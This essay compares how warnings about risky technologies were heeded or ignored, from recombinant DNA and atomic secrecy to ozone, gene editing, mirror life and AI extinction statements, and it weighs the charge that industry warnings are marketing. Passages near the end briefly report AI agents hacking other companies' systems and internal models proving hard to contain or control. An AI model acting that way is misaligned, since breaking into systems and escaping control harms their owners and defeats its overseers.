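Congress considered bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, but none became law. In early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000, and imprisonment, for breaking National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an eleven-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. The commission would also have sent inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) counts sixteen bills by 1978, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve between 1976 and 1979.

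Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm worked hard to stop the strictest bills. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that new findings had convinced some of them that the research could be done in complete safety. Berg wrote to a California legislator that he was "unalterably opposed" to the intent of a state bill. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after intense lobbying by biologists, including Norton Zinder, who had served on Berg's committee.

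Berg had a good scientific reason to change his mind. In February 1978 he wrote in a new draft letter that more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. He also had a personal reason, since the controversy was keeping him from his research. Jonathan King, the MIT biologist who had criticised the 1975 conference, complained that the NIH was weakening its guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and had no programme to measure the risks. The evidence of safety was real, but the people judging whether it was sufficient wanted to get back to work.

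Berg himself thought commercial prospects ended interest in a ban. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) adds that politicians came to see biotechnology as an important industry that Japan might seize if America faltered. But the dates limit how much industry money can explain. The industry was still mostly a prospect in 1977, and Genentech, which Herbert Boyer co-founded in 1976, did not sell shares to the public until October 1980, after the bills had died.

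Universities were the more visible lobby, and they did not oppose all regulation. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard campaigned in 1978 for a federal law, provided that it overrode local rules like those in Cambridge. Harvard had earlier withdrawn its support from a version with a weaker override. Kennedy insisted that towns should be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. At one point a congressman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft the bill.

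The bills therefore failed partly because their supporters wanted incompatible things. Personal hostility between two House committee chairmen also played a part. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), the historian Susan Wright argues that social interests settled the controversy, rather than the resolution of technical problems. That seems too strong, given how much the evidence had changed. But *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* records that a German bill also failed in 1980 after fierce resistance from research organisations, so the American bills did not fail just because two chairmen quarrelled.

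Berg had asked for a pause and for NIH guidelines, and he got both, so Congress did not dismiss his warning. The dismissed warnings came from critics like King, who wanted tighter control and faced opposition from the universities.

### Companies that followed rules they could have ignored

The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, but when a trade reporter contacted drug companies in 1977, all of them claimed to be complying voluntarily. A cynic would have expected them to ignore the guidelines. The article, preserved with Fornell's *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), adds that drug companies thought they could meet federal laws better than other laboratories.

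Historians disagree about how voluntary this was. The National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies used their powers to compel private laboratories to comply. The foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, describes companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitting proposals for review around 1980. Both accounts may be partly right. A company that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need FDA approval, so it had good reason to cooperate before being forced to.

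Some companies later sought out regulation. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, explains that new biotechnology firms around Boston had to raise money, build laboratories and dispose of waste in towns that might suddenly turn against them. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge, while the company was negotiating to build a larger plant there. Its president sampled sewer water and answered city officials' questions. Firms came to prefer places with clear rules, because investors could predict what would be allowed. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had their own rules.

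This saves the cynic's claim but makes it less useful for prediction. Companies did gain by following the rules, but few people in 1975 would have predicted that companies would want more rules. If a company can benefit from having rules or from having none, knowing that it has interests doesn't help much in predicting what it will do.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle thought that regulations were most likely to pass and last when they had both moral supporters and supporters who profited from them. In a 1983 article, he gave the example of laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Baptists could argue for the laws in public, and bootleggers could quietly help the politicians who voted for them.

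The two groups have to want the same law, but they need not cooperate or even know about each other. In 1978 the environmentalists and Harvard both wanted a statute on recombinant DNA, but they disagreed about whether it should override the towns' rules, and neither got one.

Yandle's model doesn't imply that the Baptists are insincere or wrong about alcohol. It does suggest looking closely at the details of a law, since a bootlegger would be content with a ban on selling alcohol but not with one on drinking it. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and company heads who would profit from rules that kept out competitors as the bootleggers. (Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so he had an interest in the matter too.)

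### The charge that extinction warnings are marketing

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A critic guilty of criti-hype accepts a company's exaggerated account of what its product can do and merely changes the conclusion from wonderful to terrible. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists who had not checked whether the technology worked. Others have since made a similar complaint about the companies themselves, and it comes in two versions that share some premises:

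1. A reputation for frightening power makes an AI company more attractive to customers and investors.
2. Fear of AI will also lead politicians to regulate it.
3. The largest companies will help write the rules and can afford to follow them, while smaller rivals and the makers of freely downloadable models cannot.
4. Company leaders know this, and warn of extinction for one or both of these reasons.
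5. The warnings therefore deserve no belief.

The marketing version of the argument leaves out the second and third premises. Brian Merchant, a journalist and left-wing critic of the technology industry, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that frightening talk about AI helped OpenAI sell the technology to businesses afraid of being left behind. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a related argument in *The AI Con* (2025), treating predictions of doom and of paradise as two forms of the same hype.

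On the right, the charge is more often regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering as a strategy for regulatory capture. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, made both charges about Coxon's resignation. It called the episode "an op" and suggested that Anthropic had used him because the company was falling behind OpenAI.

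Its evidence was mostly about connections. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and nobody knew what shares he still held in OpenAI. Officers of three campaign groups reposted his message within fifteen minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received money, about $5 million in total since 2024, on the advice of a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon denied coordinating his resignation with anyone.

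The speed of the reposts suggests that somebody told the campaigners in advance, but people with sincere warnings also plan their publicity. Tallinn's money is weaker evidence than it looks, because he helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, so he was worried about AI before he had any shares in the company. Coxon also wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", an odd thing for either company to want in the months before it sold shares to the public.

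### Who gains from the warning?

Many people who warn of extinction from AI have no AI product to sell. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are academics, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing a large amount of money by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Their warnings show that the fear exists outside company marketing, though they don't show that company heads are sincere.

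The premise that fear sells is also doubtful. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, observes that both Amodei and Sam Altman had softened their predictions about job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares. If frightening the public raised a company's value, they would have had more reason to do it then. This evidence is limited, though, because the predictions were about jobs rather than extinction, and a business may want a powerful product even if the public hates it.

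Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, writing that Anthropic had favoured policies that slow down the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He thought AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because models improve as their makers spend more on them. California's laws give him some support, since they place the main burdens on the largest developers. But Amodei also supports an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, and large companies could have considerable influence over such a body.

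### Why a motive does not make a claim false

The last premise is mistaken even if the others are true. A company can profit from saying something true, as a smoke alarm maker does when it says that fires kill people. Such a motive can still remove the reason to take the speaker's word.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is serious. A disinterested expert would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were serious and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. That expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50 per cent (0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2)). A company that profits from fear might warn 90 per cent of the time in either case, so its warning would provide no evidence and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

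It does not fall below 20 per cent, so people are wrong to dismiss the danger by calling the warnings marketing. The listener still has to consider the other evidence, such as the models that broke into other companies' systems. The Daily Wire thought the concerns should be taken seriously even if the people raising them had bad motives.

The history of the atomic bomb also shows that a government's motive for heeding a warning is separate from the warning's accuracy. The warning that suited the government in 1939 proved less accurate than the ones it found inconvenient in 1945.

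### What companies did about two California bills

Companies' responses to binding rules are a better test of the charge of regulatory capture than their statements about extinction. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law.

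| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plans, ability to shut a model down, outside audits, liability for catastrophic harm | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, protection for some whistleblowers |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after it had passed |
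| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it |
| Governor | Vetoed it | Signed it |

Most of the companies fought SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if they had been warning of extinction in order to get regulation. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Altman's change of position also counts against the capture theory. In May 2023 he asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models, which might well have favoured OpenAI, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

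Altman had signed a statement ranking the risk from AI with that of nuclear war, and his company then opposed a law requiring outside audits. Anthropic sought amendments in 2024 that included removing the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. These facts fit well with a narrower version of the cynic's claim, that companies may accept a warning, and even repeat it, but resist the responses that would burden them most. Anthropic's support for both final bills fits that version less well.

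By September 2026 other states had also passed AI safety laws. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the legislators who sponsored three state laws called recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot". Like Harvard in 1978, AI companies now faced several local governments each writing its own rules.

### The Joint Commitment and the bill that failed the same day

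OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary agreement of 29 September, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump also published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI. Its four-point plan focuses on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories agreed that each company was responsible for developing its technology safely, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. When reporters asked Trump why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

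Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

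Ted Cruz objected, and under that procedure one objection is enough to block the bill. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

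The version with no penalties probably suited the companies and the president, and a cynic would say that is why the companies got it. But Cruz's objection is poor evidence that the industry controls the Senate. Warner was trying to pass an unnumbered bill without a vote, so nobody learned how many senators supported it. Cruz shared the alarm about AI and was working with the Republican leader and a Democrat on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, wanted compulsory testing before release.

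Some of the companies had also said they wanted federal rules. OpenAI had published a blueprint for a national framework that included severe-risk evaluations and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements depended on prerequisites it never stated. A company can sincerely support such a plan while knowing it will take years to carry out.

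The administration had its own framework for reviewing advanced models, but outsiders could not judge it. In September, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could use it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would have required audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

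*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute in mid-October, welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but noted that other questions remained unanswered. No binding federal law on the most advanced models appears to have followed by early December. The commitment counts as institutional action because the president and the companies adopted it, but whether it changes conduct depends on audits that no law requires.

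Berg's biologists also regulated themselves, but the NIH could cut off their funds. The White House agreement has no comparable penalty, although a company that openly broke it might make Congress more willing to pass Warner's bill.

### When a warning becomes evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

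The lawsuit makes it harder to believe that future warnings are just marketing, because plaintiffs can quote a company's warnings against it in court. If the plaintiffs win, or even come close, company lawyers will have a good reason to tell executives and staff to stop talking about extinction. If they did, the public would hear less from the people who know the systems best.

Employees were still talking to reporters later that month. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

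OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Either company would lose revenue by holding back a finished model, so holding one back would be better evidence of sincerity than a statement. But a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers can still use it to build the next one, and neither company promised to stop doing that.

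## Do the same factors explain other warnings?

Each of the four explanations fits some of the original cases, but four cases are too few to tell a cause from a coincidence. Consider a factor that has no bearing on whether a warning is heeded, such as whether the warner was left-handed. If its presence in each case were decided by an independent coin toss, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of being present in every heeded case and absent in every dismissed one. The reverse pattern, which could also be mistaken for an explanation, is equally likely, so an irrelevant factor has a 1 in 8 chance of fitting all four cases perfectly.

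With four candidate factors, the chance that at least one fits perfectly by luck is about 41 per cent (1 − (7/8)<sup>4</sup>). With 24, about three should fit perfectly by luck. A list that long is realistic. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy used 24 factors in *Warnings* (2017), their book about experts who predicted disasters and persuaded nobody.

More cases would help, because with ten, only one irrelevant factor in 512 would fit perfectly by chance. But this assumes that the cases are independent, and later warners often copy earlier ones. Blue and Hogan (2024), who criticise the Asilomar model, point out that the Future of Life Institute held its own invitation-only conference and issued principles for AI before it called for a pause.

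### A single difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described a better approach in 1843. In his method of difference, an investigator finds two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. If their outcomes differ, that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. Szilard's requests for secrecy in 1939 and 1940 come close, but they differ in at least two ways, because by the second request Europe was at war and his head of department supported him. Mill thought the method hopeless for politics because no two countries are alike in every respect but one.

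Studying only famous warnings can also make governments seem biased against accurate ones. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings, half of them accurate, and tosses a coin to decide whether to heed each one. On average, it heeds 25 accurate warnings and 25 false alarms, and ignores 25 of each. People remember the 50 heeded warnings because laws followed, and the 25 accurate but ignored ones because disasters followed. They forget the 25 ignored false alarms because nothing happened. A historian who studied only the remembered cases would find that half of the heeded warnings and all of the ignored ones were accurate, and might conclude that the government was more likely to ignore a warning if it was accurate, even though it chose at random.

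AI Impacts searched for early action on novel dangers that did not much worry leading scientists at the time, and preferred cases where people acted at least fifteen years ahead. It listed only four examples, of which three were Szilard's and the fourth was H. G. Wells's novel.

### Collections of ignored warnings

Clarke and Eddy began with past disasters that somebody had predicted, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Clarke told Big Think that they looked for reasons the warnings were ignored in the warner, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. They called the warner a Cassandra, after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed. From these cases they built a "Cassandra Coefficient", which an article by IBM describes as scoring each of 24 factors high, medium, low or absent. One factor is that people find it hard to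 take a disaster seriously if nothing like it has happened before. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, they list cognitive biases among the more powerful reasons people ignore experts.

This method is weak because all the past cases were accurate warnings that failed. Even if self-interested critics appear in every one, they may appear just as often in warnings that succeeded, and Clarke and Eddy had no successes to compare. The coefficient may not work on their own cases either. A blogger at Bayesian Investor (2018) applied it to the warnings about Madoff and found that it would have given them somewhat low priority. He suspected that Clarke and Eddy would dispute some of his scores, but it is also a problem if two careful readers can score the same case so differently.

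Clarke has also suggested a simpler test of whether a warning deserves attention. According to MIT News, he said that people with a legitimate warning show their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. He added that officials typically ask a lone expert, "Who else believes you?"

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, whose first clear and credible warning dates from 1898. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did about it. The editors observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. This supports the explanation from interests without assuming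 that anyone acted in bad faith. A chapter in the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, adds an explanation that has little to do with money: some scientists wait for very strong evidence before they accept that anything causes harm.

Most cases in both volumes are again accurate warnings that nobody acted on, though PreventionWeb counts five in the second volume that show the benefits of a quick response. For the first volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

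### How common are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, collects 88 alleged cases of needless regulation, most of them from a handful of critics of regulation. It counts a case as a false alarm only if authorities had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk was absent.

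| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Needless regulation | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four was probably the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. Twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died, from a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the programme led to some deaths. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger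 was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms. Their study is good evidence against the claim that governments constantly regulate imaginary dangers, because they took their cases from people trying to prove that claim. They counted only 4 false alarms among the 88, but the true number is higher, because several of the eleven unregulated alarms were also false, including the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Some of the 32 disputed alarms may turn out to be false too. Of the 32 regulated cases in which Hansen and Tickner considered the original risk settled, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight.

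They admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently. For instance, they count monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe. Their list omits Berg's alarm about recombinant DNA, although the guidelines that followed it are arguably a fifth example of needless regulation.

### When researchers and companies restrain themselves

Berg's moratorium does appear in a smaller study that includes successes, Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. Loke looked for times when scientists or companies had coordinated, with little government involvement, to reduce a danger to other people. He started with twenty leads, spent an hour or two on each, and kept the six that most resembled AI development and had enough information. He judged Szilard's secrecy campaign and the 1975 Asilomar conference the most successful,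 and nanotechnology a failure. The other cases involved biology journals, synthetic biologists and companies that make DNA to order.

Loke found that the most successful efforts had all or nearly all of five features:

- a danger that recent events had made prominent;
- a government that looked likely to step in otherwise;
- a small field;
- support from gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers;
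- support from eminent scientists.

Szilard succeeded without a threat from the government, so that threat can't be essential. Gatekeepers are a useful addition to the four main explanations, because a journal or a big customer can hold a whole field to an agreement even when one competitor would rather break it. In 1940 the National Academy of Sciences and the journals organised a system for withholding sensitive papers on fission, which is a third difference between Szilard's failure in 1939 and his success in 1940. Large drug companies later pressed DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers.

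With six cases and five features, luck alone would produce a perfect fit in only about one in seven such studies. Hindsight is a bigger worry, because a researcher who knows that a campaign succeeded will easily find that its danger was prominent and its supporters eminent. Loke warns that he had few cases, many of them from biotechnology, and that he is not a historian.

### Ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. They soon called for an end to CFC sprays. They worked at a university rather than for a CFC manufacturer, so they were insiders only in a loose sense.

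Three of the four explanations predict that this warning would fail. Rowland and Molina were not famous and had no control over CFC production. CFCs had been on sale for four decades, and the companies that made them, led by DuPont, fought hard against restrictions. Only the fourth explanation favoured the chemists, who described a specific danger and made a specific request. Yet the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which led to the end of nearly all CFC production.

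One reason is that the first step was cheap. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could replace the gas with other propellants or a simple pump. Refrigerators were harder to change, and broader limits on CFCs came only when companies were developing substitutes. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers were still arguing about its cause when diplomats signed the treaty, so the discovery probably did more to alarm governments than to settle the science.

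The warning took thirteen years to succeed. Someone judging it in 1977 would have seen eminent supporters, a few local laws and promises of federal action. The 2023 statements on AI were only about three and a half years old in December 2026, so some verdicts on them may be premature.

### Heritable genome editing

By 2015 biologists could alter DNA cheaply with CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, called a meeting in California that January to discuss heritable editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that pass to later generations. Paul Berg and David Baltimore attended. In March the participants publicly discouraged anyone from using the technique to make babies. Another group of scientists, writing in *Nature*, wanted researchers to stop editing human reproductive cells even in the laboratory. Baltimore chaired an international summit that December. Its organisers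 said that making gene-edited babies would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support, but that laboratory research could continue.

This warning had nearly every advantage. An inventor of the tool gave it, the request was specific, nobody had yet used the tool to make a baby, and hardly anyone stood to lose money. Almost everybody complied, but in November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV.

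In 1939 a single breach ended the physicists' silence, but He's breach strengthened the restraint. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The outcomes probably differed because Joliot-Curie's paper left other physicists with little reason to stay silent, whereas He's experiment gave other scientists no reason to copy it. Scientists continued to disagree about how strict the rule should be. In 2019 Emmanuelle Charpentier, another of CRISPR's inventors, signed a call for a global moratorium with Berg and sixteen others, but Doudna did not.

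### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. They also published a technical report, which is 299 pages long according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Immune systems might fail to stop such bacteria, antibiotics might not work on them, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not attack them. The result could be incurable infections in people, animals and crops.

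The scientists called for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders not to support it, according to RTTNews' *Experts warn against development of lab grown mirror bacteria*. The J. Craig Venter Institute notes that several of them had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They were giving up a distant goal, since such an organism was probably ten to thirty years away.

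Others had raised the same danger before. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), delivered to a workshop at the US National Academies, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* urging the makers of mirror life to "consider these matters in detail before getting started". *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church told an interviewer in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, but he signed the 2024 article.

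The danger from mirror life was much the same in 1992 and 2024, so it can't by itself explain why the two warnings were received differently. Comparing the two cases by Mill's method doesn't isolate the cause, because too much else had changed. By 2024 researchers had built enzymes that could copy mirror-image genetic material. The people who gave the later warning also had a long technical analysis, a specific request and an organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to keep pressing it.

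The strongest result so far is that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that no research group is known to be trying. Other bodies have mostly given advice:

- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- The World Health Organization published WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February.
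- The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of a possible "catastrophic threat to humanity", in a brief summarised by United Nations University.
- American and Chinese arms-control organisations jointly called for national and international frameworks, and the British government promised to work on the risk, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an expert group that set out to recommend where governments should put limits. As late as 17 November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still aimed to give officials a shared set of basic facts. No binding ban appears to exist.

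The evidence for the danger has gaps. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria could evade immune systems. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that scientists could check this safely, without building anything that brings mirror life closer. He considered a moratorium on work aimed directly at creating mirror organisms a simple request, and was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not already declared one.

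There is much less agreement on the larger sacrifice of stopping research that might lead to mirror life by accident. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, would be a large step towards a mirror cell, but it would also make mirror-image drugs easier to produce. Fady would rather nobody made one, while people in biotechnology worry about losing useful treatments. Comparing support for the two restrictions comes closer to Mill's method than comparing separate cases does, because the danger, the timing and most of the people are the same.

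### Sixteen warnings compared

The table lists the main warnings. "Control" means the warners could halt a good part of the work themselves. A request is "small" if complying would require little sacrifice, and timing is "early" if the warning came before large-scale investment or use. "For" means the people who had to act had something to gain or little to lose. A question mark means a reasonable reader might code the entry differently.

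| Warning | Messenger | Danger | Request | Timing | Interests | Furthest response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent, 1934 | No control | Vague? | Small | Early | For? | Institutional action | Right |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Control? | Clear | Small | Early | Against | Changed conduct? | Overstated? |
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | No control | Clear | Small | Early | For | Institutional action | Overstated? |
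| Graphite secrecy, 1940 | Control? | Clear | Small | Early | Against? | Changed conduct | Overstated? |
| Bohr on an arms race, 1944 | No control | Clear | Large | Late | Against | Endorsement? | Right |
| Franck report and petition, 1945 | No control | Clear | Large? | Late | Against | Endorsement | Right |
| Berg, 1974 | Control | Clear | Small | Early | Against? | Changed conduct | Overstated |
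| Rowland and Molina, 1974 | No control | Clear | Large? | Late | Against | Changed conduct | Right |
| Joy, 2000 | No control | Clear | Large | Early | Against | Endorsement | Open |
| Genome editing, 2015 | Control? | Clear | Small | Early | For? | Changed conduct? | Open |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No control? | Vague | Large | Late? | Against | Endorsement | Open |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Control | Vague | Small | Late? | For | Institutional action? | Open |
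| Mirror life, 2024 | Control? | Clear | Small | Early | For? | Institutional action | Open |
| Superintelligence ban, 2025 | No control | Vague | Large | Late? | Against | Endorsement | Open |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Control | Vague? | Small | Late? | Against? | Endorsement | Open |
| Coxon, 2026 | No control | Vague | Large? | Late? | Against | Endorsement | Open |

Nine of the sixteen count as heeded, so somebody who always guessed "heeded" would be right nine times. Each factor does better than that.

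| Factor | Heeded when favourable | Heeded otherwise | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 8 of 9 | 1 of 7 | 14 |
| Early timing | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 13 |
| Messenger with control | 6 of 7 | 3 of 9 | 12 |
| Interests in favour | 5 of 5 | 4 of 11 | 12 |
| Clear danger | 7 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 11 |

The differences between the factors are too small to mean much. Small requests were usually early as well, and size and timing predict the same outcome for thirteen of the sixteen warnings. Of the other three, Joy's essay and the extinction statement fit the size of the request, while "Pacing the Frontier" fits timing. That letter was barely four months old in early December 2026, and if a government acts on it, the size of the request will fit fifteen warnings and timing twelve.

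The sixteen warnings are also far from independent, because six concern the atomic bomb and five concern AI, and many of the same people were involved within each group. Knowing the outcomes may have influenced the codings too, most obviously for interests, since it is easy to assume that whoever refused to act had something to lose.

Comparing requests within a single warning gives better evidence that the size of the request matters. Scientists agree more readily not to build mirror bacteria than to give up mirror ribosomes. The signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for a pause and for government oversight on the same day, and got some oversight but no pause.

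### Are accurate warnings more likely to succeed?

The danger has become reasonably clear for eight of the sixteen warnings. People heeded two of the four that were right and all four that overstated the danger. This is weak evidence that exaggeration helps a warning get heeded. If accuracy made no difference, chance alone would still produce a split like this about one time in five (6/28), and three of the four overstated warnings rest on the same mistaken fear, that Germany was close to a bomb.

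The table also contains no overstated warning that people ignored. Such warnings exist, as the scare about coffee and cancer shows, but they rarely become famous enough to be included in a comparison like this. Adding a few dozen of them would make accurate warnings look much more successful, while more cases like asbestos would do the opposite. Nobody has a list of all the warnings that insiders have given, so nobody can say how much being right improves a warning's chance of being heeded.

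A warning's accuracy can influence an audience only through the evidence available at the time, and in 1974 that evidence was thin for both Berg's warning and Rowland and Molina's. Accuracy mattered more later. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules as experiments with recombinant DNA turned out to be safe, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 and 1992 as measurements confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone.
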